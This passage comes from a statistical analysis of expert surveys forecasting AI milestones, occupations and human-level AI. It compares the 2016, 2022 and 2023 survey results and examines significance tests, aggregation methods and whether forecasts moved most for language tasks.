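| Transcribe speech in noise | earlier | by 2028 | 2.7 |
| Answer factoid questions using the web | earlier | by 2028 | 1.6 |
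| Beat the best at Go after equal practice | earlier | 2030–2033 | 1.6 |
| Work out the laws of a virtual world | earlier | 2035 | −3.5 |
| Recognise an object seen once | earlier | by about 2030 | 1.2 |
| Fake a new song by a particular artist | earlier | by 2028 | 2.4 |
| Translate speech learned from subtitled films | earlier | by 2028 | 2.7 |
| Staff a telephone banking line | earlier | by 2028 | 1.2 |
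| Read text aloud like a voice actor | earlier | by 2028 | 1.9 |
| Play a random new game as well as a novice | earlier | by about 2030 | 2.4 |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | earlier | by about 2030 | 1.9 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | later | by 2028 | 0.2 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | later | by 2028 | 1.2 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | later | by 2028 | 1.0 |
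| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | later | by 2028 | 1.6 |
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | later | by 2028 | 0.2 |
| Learn to sort long lists | later | by about 2030 | 0.9 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | later | by about 2030 | −0.4 |
| Fold laundry | later | by about 2030 | 0.7 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | later | 2030–2033 | −0.4 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | later | by 2028 | −0.5 |
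| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | probably later | 2045 | −0.1 |

The "earlier" and "later" entries assume that the list continues past zero to the milestones that moved later, rather than ranking changes by size regardless of direction. The last column supports this assumption. Of the nine milestones that came less than a year closer or moved further away, seven are among the last ten in the list, and an eighth is publishable theorems.

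The ninth, the virtual-world task, is hard to explain. Its place in the list implies an earlier date, yet respondents given fixed probabilities put it 3.5 years further away than in 2022. Those given fixed years may have moved strongly the other way, and so few people answered in 2022 that chance could explain much of this.

The average shift of 1.0 year is probably slightly too large. The published dates appear to add the forecast number of years to the survey year and ignore the month, since 24 years from 2023 gives 2047 for HLMI and 93 years gives 2116 for FAOL. This treats the surveys as 12 months apart instead of 15. Counting the extra three months reduces the average shift to about 0.7 or 0.8 years, and any milestone whose published date moved earlier by less than three months actually moved later.

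### The largest shifts

The forecast date for AI writing a bestseller moved furthest. According to AI Impacts, the expected time remaining fell by more than half, putting the date at about 2030. Since that was about seven years away in 2023, the 2022 respondents must have expected it to take at least 14 years, until 2036 or later.

The forecast date for the bestseller moved earlier by between 6 and 12 years. The upper limit follows from the standard deviation, because none of 32 numbers can be more than 31/√32, or about 5.5, standard deviations from their mean. With a mean shift of 1.0 year and a standard deviation of 2.0, no milestone can have moved earlier by more than about 12 years. The 2016 respondents had put the bestseller in 2049, so somewhere between a third and two-thirds of the movement since then came in the 15 months after the 2022 survey.

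The 32 milestones moved earlier by a net 32 years, or one year on average, and the bestseller accounts for at least six of those years. The other 31 moved earlier by no more than about 0.8 years on average.

The next largest shifts were for translating a newly discovered language, competing in the Putnam math competition, writing simple Python code and answering questions without settled answers. The size of each shift depends on the measure. Answering questions without settled answers had the fifth-largest shift in the combined forecast but the second-largest among respondents given fixed probabilities, who put it five years closer than in 2022. Writing simple Python code had the earliest 2023 date of all 32 milestones.

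The forecast dates for the two mathematics milestones were about ten years apart in 2016 and further apart by 2023. The Putnam date was then between 2030 and 2033, while the theorem date was 2045, probably slightly later than in 2022. Researchers who expected AI to solve difficult problems with known answers soon did not also expect it to produce new mathematics soon.

Most of the milestones with large shifts involve text. One exception is the 5 km race for a two-legged robot, which had the eighth-largest shift in the combined forecast and the third-largest among respondents given fixed probabilities.

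### Tasks that barely moved or moved later

The last four milestones in the list, starting from the bottom, are StarCraft played from video of the screen, LEGO, laundry and the full set of Atari games. Respondents given fixed probabilities put StarCraft, LEGO and the Atari games slightly more years away than in 2022. Because 15 months had passed between the surveys, these dates moved later by about 1.7 years. Laundry was 0.7 years closer than in 2022, so its date moved later by about 0.6 years.

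The passage of time explains little of this change, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys were much closer together than the 2016 and 2022 surveys. For the early respondent in the first section's example, 15 months without success would move the even-chance date later by only about six weeks.

The high-school history essay is in this group, although one would expect its date to have moved much earlier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of risks from AI, lists the essay and answering easily searchable questions as two milestones that researchers in 2022 expected to take years and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached within months.

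The forecast date for the essay milestone probably moved slightly later, because the essay is ninth from the bottom of the list, among the milestones that moved later. Respondents given fixed probabilities put it 1.24 years closer in 2023 than in 2022. Almost exactly that much time had passed between the surveys, so their date changed by no more than a few weeks. Grace and colleagues do not report the essay's two dates, but they have published the anonymised answers, which readers can use to recalculate them.

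The essay milestone's date may have moved little partly because it was already close, which left little room for an earlier forecast. It was the second earliest of the 32 in 2023. But this can't be the whole explanation, since respondents brought the Python milestone forward by more and ended with an even earlier date.

### Occupations

Among the four occupations, the forecast date for AI researcher moved the most, by about 25 years earlier according to AI Impacts. On the fixed-probabilities measure, AI researcher came 21.8 years closer, surgeon 5.9 and retail salesperson 3.5, while truck driver moved 0.1 years further away.

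Grace and colleagues write that the dates for all four occupations moved earlier, but their other results suggest that the date for truck driver moved slightly later. In the chart that lists milestones by size of drop, truck driver is between LEGO and laundry, both of which appear to have moved later. The shift for truck driver was small in either direction, and its 2023 date was about 2035.

In the 2023 survey, the retail date was between 2031 and 2035 and the surgeon date was after 2050. The AI researcher date was later still, even though it had moved much earlier since 2022, so the 2022 date cannot have been before the mid-2070s. The 2023 date for AI researcher is hard to reconcile with respondents' forecast of an even chance of HLMI by 2047, because HLMI would include the tasks of AI research. Respondents also expected that in 2042 AI would be able to carry out a machine-learning study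 and write it up for a leading conference. As with FAOL, questions about jobs produced much later dates than questions about tasks.

Respondents also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and forecast when that would happen. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities respondents put this date about 32 years closer than in 2022. The respondents were AI researchers, and in 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of the sciences and healthcare.

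### HLMI and FAOL

On both questions about human-level AI, the 50% dates moved much further than those for individual tasks.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in the 15 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by one year over the previous six years. Both question formats in 2023 gave a shorter forecast than the 2022 figure of about 37 years, which combined the two formats. The longer of the two 2023 forecasts, from respondents given fixed years, was 34 years.

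The FAOL date is less certain. It moved later between 2016 and 2022, and the 2023 survey more than reversed that move. When Adamczewski reran the 2023 answers with the same kind of curve and the same averaging method, he got 2110 instead of 2116, although his HLMI date matched the published one. This six-year difference is larger than the shift of almost any single task, but small compared with the FAOL date's 48-year shift.

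Comparing these shifts with the one-year average for tasks exaggerates the difference, because a distant date can move by more years. The time remaining fell by 37% for HLMI (from 38 years to 24) and by 35% for FAOL (from 142 to 93). Using the published dates, the time remaining for the average task fell by about two years. Half of the 32 tasks were five years away or less in 2023. For a task that went from seven years away to five, the fall is 29%, which is close to the other two.

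The forecast date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027, which is about as much as the dates for the tasks moved.

### 2023 dates that were still later than in 2016

Despite the shift since 2022, many tasks still had later dates in 2023 than in the 2016 survey. Seven of these tasks were bound to have later dates because their 2016 dates had passed by October 2023. They were Angry Birds, poker, laundry, StarCraft, sorting long lists, the 20-minute Atari task and factoid questions.

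The 2023 dates in the table above add four more:

- LEGO went from 2024.8 to 2030 or later.
- Explaining moves in games went from 2026.6 to 2030 or later.
- The 5 km race went from 2028.2 to 2030 or later.
- The laws of a virtual world went from 2031 to 2035.

Seven other tasks probably belong with these: transcribing speech, amateur-level translation, telephone banking, all Atari games, reading aloud, the history essay and the Top 40 song. They are among the 15 tasks marked "later" in the previous section, but Grace and colleagues do not make clear whether their count uses the 2022 dates or the 2023 ones.

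Four tasks had earlier dates in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 one. Three of them, the bestseller, the Putnam competition and publishable theorems, had also been earlier in 2022. The fourth, Go after equal practice, was only slightly earlier. Respondents in 2016 put it at the start of 2034, and those in 2023 gave it at least an even chance within ten years, so by October 2033 at the latest. Its 2022 date was later than its 2016 date, so the whole reversal happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

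The published results do not show whether forecasts for the remaining ten tasks moved earlier or later between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Two of these tasks, writing simple Python code and answering questions without settled answers, had some of the largest shifts since 2022. However, their forecast dates in the 2016 survey were already 2024.6 and 2026.4, respectively, and their dates in the 2023 survey are known only to fall before the end of 2028.

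Three of the four occupations (truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon) still had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. The date for truck driver had moved the most, from 2027 to about 2035. The 10% dates for HLMI and FAOL were also later than in 2016, by two years for HLMI and one year for FAOL, although both 50% dates were earlier. The 2023 respondents thought human-level AI was less likely to arrive within a few years than the 2016 respondents had thought, but more likely to arrive by the middle of the century.

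## Which of the 2022 to 2023 shifts are larger than chance

Different people answered the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the forecast dates would have differed even if no researcher had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues tested whether the difference for each milestone was larger than chance would explain. For seven of the 32 tasks, it was significant at the usual 5% level. None of these seven differences remains significant after a standard correction for running 32 tests, and the fifteen months between the surveys probably account for part of each one. Neither the number of tests nor the time between surveys is enough to explain the drop in the HLMI forecast.

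### How the test works

The test uses only people who were given fixed probabilities, and only one of their three answers, the number of years until the milestone has a 50% chance of being feasible. Comparing the mean answers for 2022 and 2023 would not work, because a few huge answers dominate the means.

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares *trimmed means*. A trimmed mean is the average of the answers left after discarding a fixed share of the highest and the same share of the lowest. They do not give the share they discarded, but 20% from each end is a common default.

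Suppose ten people in the first survey answer 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 10, 30 and 1,000 years, and ten in the second answer 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 8, 20 and 50. The ordinary averages are 107 and 10, which looks like a collapse. After discarding the two lowest and two highest answers in each group, the averages are 6.2 and 4.5. The test statistic divides the difference between the trimmed means by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance:

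T = (m₁ − m₂) / √(d₁ + d₂), where d = (n − 1)s² / (h(h − 1))

Here m is a group's trimmed mean, n is the number of answers and h is the number left after trimming. s² is the variance of all n answers after replacing each trimmed answer with the nearest one kept. In the example the standard error is 2.1 years and T is 0.78, so chance could easily have produced the difference.

To turn T into a probability, Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap. They shifted the two sets of answers so that their trimmed means were equal, then ran thousands of rounds in which they drew new samples at random from the shifted answers and recalculated T. The p-value is the share of rounds that gave a T at least as extreme as the real one. The p-values in the appendix that lists all the tests are multiples of 0.0002, which suggests 5,000 rounds. For the bestseller, p is 0.0038, or 19 rounds in 5,000.

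The p-value is calculated separately for each milestone, so the same T can give different p-values. Reading text aloud and making a video from a new angle have nearly the same T (2.10 and 2.09), but their p-values are 0.075 and 0.037. With small and lopsided samples, a p-value just under 0.05 should not count for much more than one just over it.

Grace and colleagues did not report the same test for people who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities instead of dates. Those probabilities are hard to compare directly because "within ten years" meant 2032 in the 2022 survey and 2033 in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues also did not test the combined forecasts, which produced the published 50% dates. The tests therefore cover about half of the answers behind each shift.

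### Correcting for 32 tests

If forecasts had not changed between the surveys, 32 tests at a 5% threshold would still produce 1.6 significant results on average. The table lists the seven tasks with shifts significant at 5%, along with the threshold each would need to meet under a correction described below.

| Milestone | Years closer in 2023 | p-value | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 6.1 | 0.0038 | 0.0016 |
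| Translate speech learned from subtitled films | 2.7 | 0.0072 | 0.0031 |
| Transcribe speech in noise | 2.7 | 0.0116 | 0.0047 |
| Answer questions without settled answers | 5.0 | 0.0258 | 0.0063 |
| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 3.5 | 0.0362 | 0.0078 |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 1.9 | 0.0366 | 0.0094 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2.3 | 0.0398 | 0.0109 |

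The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0016. Even the p-value for the bestseller milestone is more than twice that. The correction limits the chance of any false positive in the list, which is a strict standard for exploratory work.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own threshold, shown in the last column. None of the 32 tasks meets its threshold when the limit is 5%, but all seven would pass if it were 20%.

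Which shifts pass as larger than chance depends on which tests are corrected together. Grace and colleagues ran 39 tests in all, including those for HLMI, FAOL and the occupations. When the Benjamini–Hochberg method is applied to all 39, six pass: HLMI, FAOL, AI researcher, retail salesperson, writing a bestseller and translating speech from subtitled films. The last two pass because the strong results for human-level AI raise the thresholds for every test ranked below them. Only HLMI also passes Bonferroni's correction.

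Seven significant results out of 32 is still more than chance should produce, since seven or more would occur by chance only about once in a thousand attempts if the tests were independent. So the answers as a group did change between 2022 and 2023, although the tests don't reliably show which tasks' forecasts changed. Some of this change could come from the passage of time, without respondents revising the dates they predicted.

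### The fifteen months between the surveys

If Yuen's test compares the number of years remaining, it counts the time between the surveys as a difference, even for a milestone whose forecast date did not change.

The test probably compares years remaining rather than calendar dates, though Grace and colleagues do not say so directly. They describe the HLMI result as a difference in "predicted time until a 50% chance", and respondents gave their answers in years from the survey.

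The results also suggest that the test compared years remaining, not calendar dates. Ten of the tasks that moved later in the combined forecast are at the bottom of the published chart, and seven of those ten have a positive difference in the test results. If the test compared calendar dates, people given fixed probabilities would have moved those seven dates earlier while the combined forecast moved them later. If it compared years remaining, a date moved later whenever the years remaining fell by less than the time between the surveys, and nine of the ten tasks fit that pattern. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could settle the question by repeating the test.

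The midpoints of the 2022 and 2023 surveys were 1.28 years apart. Across all 32 tasks, the forecast time remaining fell by an average of 1.64 years, which is 0.36 years, or about four months, more than the time that passed. The standard error of that average is about 0.31 years, so the extra four months could easily be chance. The time remaining fell by more than 1.28 years for 19 tasks and by less for 13.

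Subtracting 1.28 years from each task's difference and its 95% confidence interval gives an estimate of how far the calendar date moved. The table shows the seven tasks that were significant in the original test and three others whose intervals exclude zero after the subtraction. Negative numbers mean the date moved later.

| Milestone | Years earlier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 4.8 | 1.1 to 8.4 |
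| Answer questions without settled answers | 3.7 | −0.2 to 7.6 |
| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 2.3 | −1.0 to 5.5 |
| Transcribe speech in noise | 1.5 | −0.2 to 3.1 |
| Translate speech learned from subtitled films | 1.4 | −0.5 to 3.4 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 1.0 | −1.1 to 3.0 |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 0.6 | −1.1 to 2.4 |
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | −1.1 | −1.9 to −0.2 |
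| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | −1.7 | −3.1 to −0.4 |
| Work out the laws of a virtual world | −4.8 | −8.5 to −1.2 |

Only the bestseller's forecast date moved earlier by more than its margin of error. Three other dates moved later by more than theirs, although none of the three shifts was significant in the original test. The same four shifts exceed their margins of error using the fourteen months that Grace and colleagues mention instead of fifteen. With 32 tasks, four or more results like these would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and none of the four would remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. The bestseller's p-value rises from 0.004 to about 0.01 or 0.02.

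The later dates for Angry Birds and StarCraft do not necessarily reflect growing pessimism. Respondents in both years thought these tasks were only a few years away, and the same number of years counted from 2023 instead of 2022 gives a later date. The virtual-world result is more doubtful, because the combined forecast appears to have moved in the opposite direction.

The shifts for human-level AI are much larger than the time between the surveys. After subtracting that time, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 11.2 years earlier, with an interval of 6.3 to 16.1 years. The interval is 12 to 61 years for full automation of labor (FAOL) and 7 to 34 years for AI researcher. Retail salesperson had a p-value of 0.006, but its interval runs from slightly below zero to 4.7 years, so its date may not have moved.

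### The average shift across tasks

The published average shift of 1.0 year comes from the combined forecasts, which use both question formats, so the test results above don't directly contradict it. But Grace and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.18 years, about half what their other numbers imply. For 32 shifts with a standard deviation of 2.0 years, the standard error of the average is 2.0/√32, or 0.35 years. Their figure would be correct for 128 shifts, and they don't explain how they calculated it.

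With the larger standard error, the 95% interval for the average shift is 0.3 to 1.7 years instead of 0.6 to 1.4. The published dates seem to leave out three months between the surveys, and counting those months lowers the interval to 0.0 to 1.4 years. The average task date probably moved earlier, but the evidence is close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

Even 0.35 may be too small, because it is calculated as if the 32 shifts were independent. Each respondent answered about several tasks, so if the 2023 respondents happened to be more optimistic, all the dates would have moved earlier together.

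The test results also give little evidence that some tasks' forecasts truly shifted more than others. Dividing each task's difference by its T gives the standard error, which is about 1.4 years for a typical task. The measured differences had a standard deviation of 1.7 years, but errors of this size would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.6 years even if all 32 tasks had come closer by the same amount.

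Most of the variation between tasks in these answers is therefore noise, and a task's rank in the middle of the list means very little. A test that gives more weight to precisely measured tasks finds slightly more variation than chance would produce (p is about 0.02), but the excess disappears when Angry Birds and StarCraft are left out. The combined forecasts draw on about twice as many answers, so their ranking should be more reliable, though probably not by much.

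### Too few answers in 2022

A forecast may have changed even if the result is not significant. The 95% interval for a typical task extends about 2.9 years either side of the estimate, so the test would often miss a real change of two or three years. The forecast for the Putnam competition moved 2.9 years closer, a larger shift than for most of the significant tasks, but its interval runs from 4.9 years further away to 10.8 years closer.

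The 2022 survey is the main reason for this imprecision. Grace and colleagues do not report how many answers each task received that year, but they screened 5,218 answers to milestone questions of all kinds. Subtracting the answers about HLMI, FAOL and occupations leaves roughly 3,500, or about 110 per task before exclusions. If everyone had answered four questions, there would be about 90 per task. The estimate is a little higher, perhaps because people who had taken earlier surveys received a longer questionnaire. Only half of the respondents had the fixed-probabilities format, so each test probably compares 45 to 55 answers from 2022 with about 125 from 2023.

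With 50 answers from 2022 and 125 from 2023, the 2022 answers contribute about 70% of the variance in the estimated change. Surveying an unlimited number of people in 2023 would have narrowed the intervals by only 15%. No later survey can reduce the uncertainty from the 2022 sample, because nobody can now collect more opinions from before ChatGPT.

### Changes in who answered

To check whether the four venues added in 2023 affected the results, Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 dates by venue. The dates differed by less than 0.6 years for 30 of the 32 tasks and by 0.2 years for HLMI. The other two tasks were telephone banking, which differed by 1.3 years, and beating professional testers at all Atari games, which differed by 4.5 years.

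The Atari difference is more than twice the standard deviation of all the shifts between 2022 and 2023, even though it comes from a single survey that everyone answered in the same month. People who publish at AAAI have no obvious reason to hold such different views about Atari. The difference more likely comes from how the combined date is calculated, because the year in which an average curve crosses 50% can jump when the curve is flat and the sample is small. If so, similar jumps could have affected other tasks in the smaller 2022 sample.

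How much the new venues moved the 2023 dates depends on which groups Grace and colleagues compared. Their table's title describes a comparison between authors from the two original conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and authors from the four new venues. The new-venue authors made up about 42% of the sample, so a difference of 4.5 years would have moved the combined Atari date by roughly two years. Elsewhere, they describe comparing the NeurIPS and ICML authors with the full sample, in which case the new venues moved the date by the full 4.5 years. The second reading would help explain why most of the differences are so small, because the two groups would share more than half their members.

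On either reading, the new venues had little effect on the other tasks, except telephone banking and possibly FAOL, where the difference was 6.3 years. Their effect on the Atari date is large enough that it could account for the date's entire apparent move later between 2022 and 2023, or could have made that move smaller.

The venue comparison would not reveal other changes in the mix of respondents. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they made up 39% of those whose region Grace and colleagues could classify. If their share had risen by ten percentage points since 2022, the HLMI date would have moved earlier by only about one year. Even a sample made up entirely of people educated in Asia would not produce the 13-year drop. The dates for individual tasks moved by only about a year on average, so a modest change in the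 mix could matter more there, but Grace and colleagues do not break the task forecasts down by region.

### Changes in the questionnaire and the coding

The questionnaire also changed a little. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions changes to the order and flow of the questions. Earlier questions may affect how people answer later ones, as the gap between HLMI and FAOL suggests. According to AI Impacts, respondents in 2022 who had taken the 2016 or 2019 survey received the questions they had answered before instead of a random selection. This helps to track individual opinions, but it means that the 2022 answers for some tasks came partly from people who had already made forecasts for them.

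In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022. The analysts rejected 7.6% of the milestone answers in 2023 and 4.2% in 2022, mostly because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time. The analysts applied the same rules in both years, so the difference probably comes more from the respondents than from the analysis. The published results don't show whether it affected any of the forecast dates.

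In 2022 the analysts coded "never" as the longest time anyone else had given, and in 2023 they coded it as 100 million years. This change should make almost no difference for the tasks. Yuen's test discards the largest answers, so it doesn't matter whether "never" counts as 500 years or 100 million, as long as fewer people give that answer than the test trims. In the combined forecast, either number adds a curve that stays close to zero for the next few decades, and all the task dates fall within that time.

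The change in how "never" answers were coded could affect FAOL more because its 2022 date was 142 years away. If the longest answer in 2022 was a few hundred years, someone who said "never" would have contributed a small probability of FAOL before 2164 that year, but none in 2023. This would make the 2023 date slightly too late by comparison, so the coding change may have hidden part of the FAOL shift but can't have created it.

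### Different ways of combining the answers

In his December 2024 reanalysis, Adamczewski tested how much the 2023 dates for HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations depend on the statistical choices made in analyzing the answers.

The type of curve made very little difference, even though the gamma curves fitted more than 15% of respondents extremely badly. Part of the problem was the fitting rule, which treats an error of five percentage points near 99% the same as one near 50%, although the error near 99% is a much bigger mistake. Switching to a rule that penalises such errors more heavily improved the individual fits but barely moved the combined curve. Other standard curves gave similar results.

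Two other choices made a large difference. He used the median probability at each year instead of the average, and he merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, weighted equally, because in his view the two questions describe nearly the same event.

| 2023 forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaged gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
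| Both merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged forecast has an 80% date earlier than either of the original forecasts. This comes from using the median, since merging alone would give an average that lies between the two original curves. The median is not affected by how extreme the outlying opinions are, so the minority who think full automation is centuries away no longer lower the curve. The minority who expect it very soon no longer raise the curve either, which moves the 20% date later.

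In the middle, the two effects roughly cancel. If we interpolate between the published points, a simple average of the HLMI and FAOL curves would also reach 50% in the early 2070s. So most of the 26-year difference between the HLMI date and the merged date seems to come from including FAOL rather than from using the median.

Adamczewski did not reanalyse the 32 tasks or the 2022 answers, so his results do not directly show whether the shifts between surveys would remain under a different method. His finding about curves may not apply well to the tasks, because most of their dates fall within the first ten years, where the choice of curve matters more, whereas the HLMI date is 24 years away, within the range that the fixed-years questions covered.

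The choice between the average and the median could matter for the tasks too. Suppose three people put a task's even-chance date 5, 10 and 50 years away, and each has the curve with shape 3 from the earlier example. The averaged curve reaches 50% at 10.8 years and the median curve at 10. If the middle respondent then halves every answer, the date from the averaged curve falls by 3.5 years and the date from the median curve by 5. If instead the most pessimistic respondent halves every answer, the first date falls by about nine months and the second doesn't change. Two methods that give nearly the same date in one survey can therefore give shifts that differ by a year or more, which is as large as the average shift that Grace and colleagues report.

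Yuen's test avoids both problems because it uses the number of years each person wrote down, without fitting curves. Its results for HLMI and the bestseller therefore don't depend on the choices Adamczewski questioned. Someone could run a similar check on the other tasks using his code and the published answers from both surveys.

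## Whether forecasts moved most where progress had been seen

If researchers changed their forecasts because of ChatGPT and the language models that followed it, the forecast dates should have moved earlier most for language tasks and least for robots and games. The averages fit this pattern. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, language tasks came about 2.7 years closer, while other tasks came about 1.0 year closer, which is less than the time between the surveys. But several tasks don't fit the pattern, and it doesn't explain the much larger drop in the HLMI forecast.

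In February 2023, before that year's survey, an analyst at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared the 2016 forecasts with what AI could do. The analyst judged that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the 2016 respondents expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

### Grouping the tasks by field

The table below averages the results that Grace and colleagues published for respondents given the fixed-probabilities format. The last column subtracts the 1.28 years between the surveys, so a negative number means the calendar date moved later.

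| Field | Tasks | Years closer | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, answering questions and code | 6 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Music | 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Speech and translation | 6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Robotics | 3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Vision | 3 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Games | 8 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Mathematics, science and algorithms | 4 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| All tasks | 32 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The writing group contains the bestseller, the history essay, the Python task and the three question-answering tasks. The speech and translation group includes telephone banking and reading aloud. The games group includes explaining moves, and the last group contains the Putnam competition, publishable theorems, sorting and the virtual world.

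Among these respondents, the language and music tasks accounted for the entire average move to earlier dates. The dates for the other 18 tasks moved later by about five months on average.

Forecasts for the 12 tasks in the two language groups moved 2.7 years closer on average, compared with 1.0 for the other 20 tasks. The 1.7-year gap has a standard error of about 0.5, so chance would rarely produce it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that most of the variation between individual tasks is noise, because an average of a dozen tasks is much more precise than any one of them. A more optimistic sample in 2023 would have brought the forecasts for both groups closer and left the gap about the same.

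The combined forecasts, which use both question formats, follow a similar pattern. Forecasts moved earlier for 11 of the 12 language tasks, all except the essay. They also moved earlier for 10 of the other 20 tasks, including only 4 of the 11 robot and game tasks. If the 21 earlier dates had been spread at random across the 32 tasks, the chance of 11 or more falling on language tasks would have been about one in fifty.

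The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The language average falls to 2.1 years without two tasks, writing a bestseller and answering questions without settled answers. The average for the other tasks rises to 1.2 years without the virtual-world task. Leaving out all three reduces the gap to 0.9 years, less than twice its standard error. This is a strict test because it removes the results that most favour the hypothesis.

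### Other ways of dividing the tasks

Someone else could reasonably sort the tasks differently. Explaining a game move is a kind of writing, for example, and a system would enter the Putnam competition by producing text. One alternative is to divide the tasks by what the system works with:

- Eleven tasks involve only or mainly text, including the two mathematics tasks and explaining moves. They came 2.6 years closer.
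- Six involve sound (transcription, reading aloud, telephone banking, translating speech and the two music tasks). They came 2.3 years closer.
- The other 15 came 0.7 years closer.

Forecasts for tasks involving sound moved nearly as much as those for text tasks, although ChatGPT handled only text when OpenAI released it. Researchers had other evidence about speech from Whisper, a speech-recognition system that OpenAI released in September 2022. Rethink Priorities judged Whisper good enough to meet the transcription milestone. Transcription was one of the seven tasks whose forecasts shifted significantly at the 5% level before any correction.

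Progress can also be measured by which tasks AI had already done. Rethink Priorities judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023. Those ten came 2.0 years closer and the other 22 came 1.5 years closer, a difference too small to mean much. Among the ten, the five language tasks came 2.8 years closer and the other five came 1.2 years closer. Whether AI had achieved a task mattered less than whether the achievement was recent. Poker was one of the ten, but Pluribus had beaten top players in 2019, so respondents in 2023 had little new reason to revise that date.

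Vision is a similar case. Grace and colleagues cite the 2024 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index, which lists image classification among the benchmarks where AI had surpassed people. It did so years before the 2022 survey, and the forecast dates for the vision tasks hardly moved.

The forecasts for occupations fit the pattern loosely. In 2016 respondents expected truck drivers to be automated in 11 years and retail salespeople in 15, so the two forecasts had similar room to shorten. Automation of retail sales, which consists largely of talking to customers, came closer between 2022 and 2023, while automation of truck driving did not. Automation of surgery came closer by more than either, even though surgery depends on physical skill, but it was also expected much later.

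### Tasks that moved more or less than expected

The 5 km race for a two-legged robot accounts for almost all of the robotics average, which would be 0.1 years if it included only laundry and LEGO. The race's result could be chance, since the error on this estimate would put about one task in twenty that far above the average of the non-language tasks. However, the race is also among the ten largest shifts in the combined forecast. If the shift is real, language models are an unlikely cause, since running faster than the best human runners depends mainly on a robot's legs, motors and batteries.

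The virtual-world task is an exception in the opposite direction, as its date moved later. It alone brings the average for the mathematics and science group down to zero from 1.2 years, which is about the same as for robotics and vision. The later date may be due to chance, since the combined forecast seems to have moved earlier.

Forecasts for the two mathematics tasks also moved differently, with the Putnam competition 2.9 years closer in 2023 and publishable theorems 0.1 years further away. A possible reason is that Putnam problems resemble the exam questions that chatbots were getting better at, while the theorem milestone requires a system to decide for itself what is worth proving, and to do so "routinely and autonomously". A respondent impressed by GPT-4 might well have brought forward only the Putnam date.

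But the data are too imprecise to confirm that respondents made this distinction. The difference between the two changes is 3.0 years, with a standard error of more than four years. The combined forecasts are better evidence that they did, because only the Putnam date moved much earlier. The AI Index for 2024 reported that AI still trailed people in competition-level mathematics, so respondents who brought the Putnam date forward must have been extrapolating from other kinds of progress.

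### The essay and the floor effect

The forecast date for the high-school history essay hardly moved, although this seems the most obvious task for ChatGPT to have affected. Part of the reason is that the date was already so near that it had little room to move earlier.

If respondents in 2022 put the essay four years away, an unchanged date would be 2.7 years away by the 2023 survey. The date could have moved earlier by at most 2.7 years, even if every respondent in 2023 had said the essay was already feasible. The bestseller was at least 14 years away in 2022, and its date could have moved earlier by more than 12 years, so the essay's shift could not have matched the bestseller's.

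The floor explains why the essay's shift couldn't be large, but respondents used almost none of the room they had.

In practice, the floor may be a few years rather than zero. The question was how many years it would take for a task to become feasible, which assumes it isn't feasible yet. People may answer two or three years even for something they think AI can nearly do. One reader of the Rethink Priorities analysis complained that respondents in 2022 put several milestones five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months.

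Such a habit would move near dates later with each new survey, which could partly explain the low average for games. In 2016, respondents put the eight games about seven years away on average, closer than any other field.

The respondents may also have doubted that chatbots could write a good essay. In February 2023, Rethink Priorities judged that AI had not yet achieved this milestone, which requires an essay that earns high grades and gets past plagiarism detectors. Its analyst cited a high-school teacher who gave two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less, and a university essay on social policy that barely passed with 53. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so this assessment may have been out of date by October, but some respondents may still have been judging by the earlier model.

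### Shifts as a percentage of the time remaining

Distant dates have more room to move before they reach the floor, and they may also move more because a change in the expected speed of progress shifts every forecast by the same proportion. If a forecaster thinks a task needs an amount of further progress W, and that progress comes at speed v, the time remaining is W/v. Someone who decides that progress is 25% faster than they thought will cut the time remaining in every forecast by a fifth. A task five years away becomes four years away, a shift of one year, and a task 40 years away becomes 32 years away, a shift of eight.

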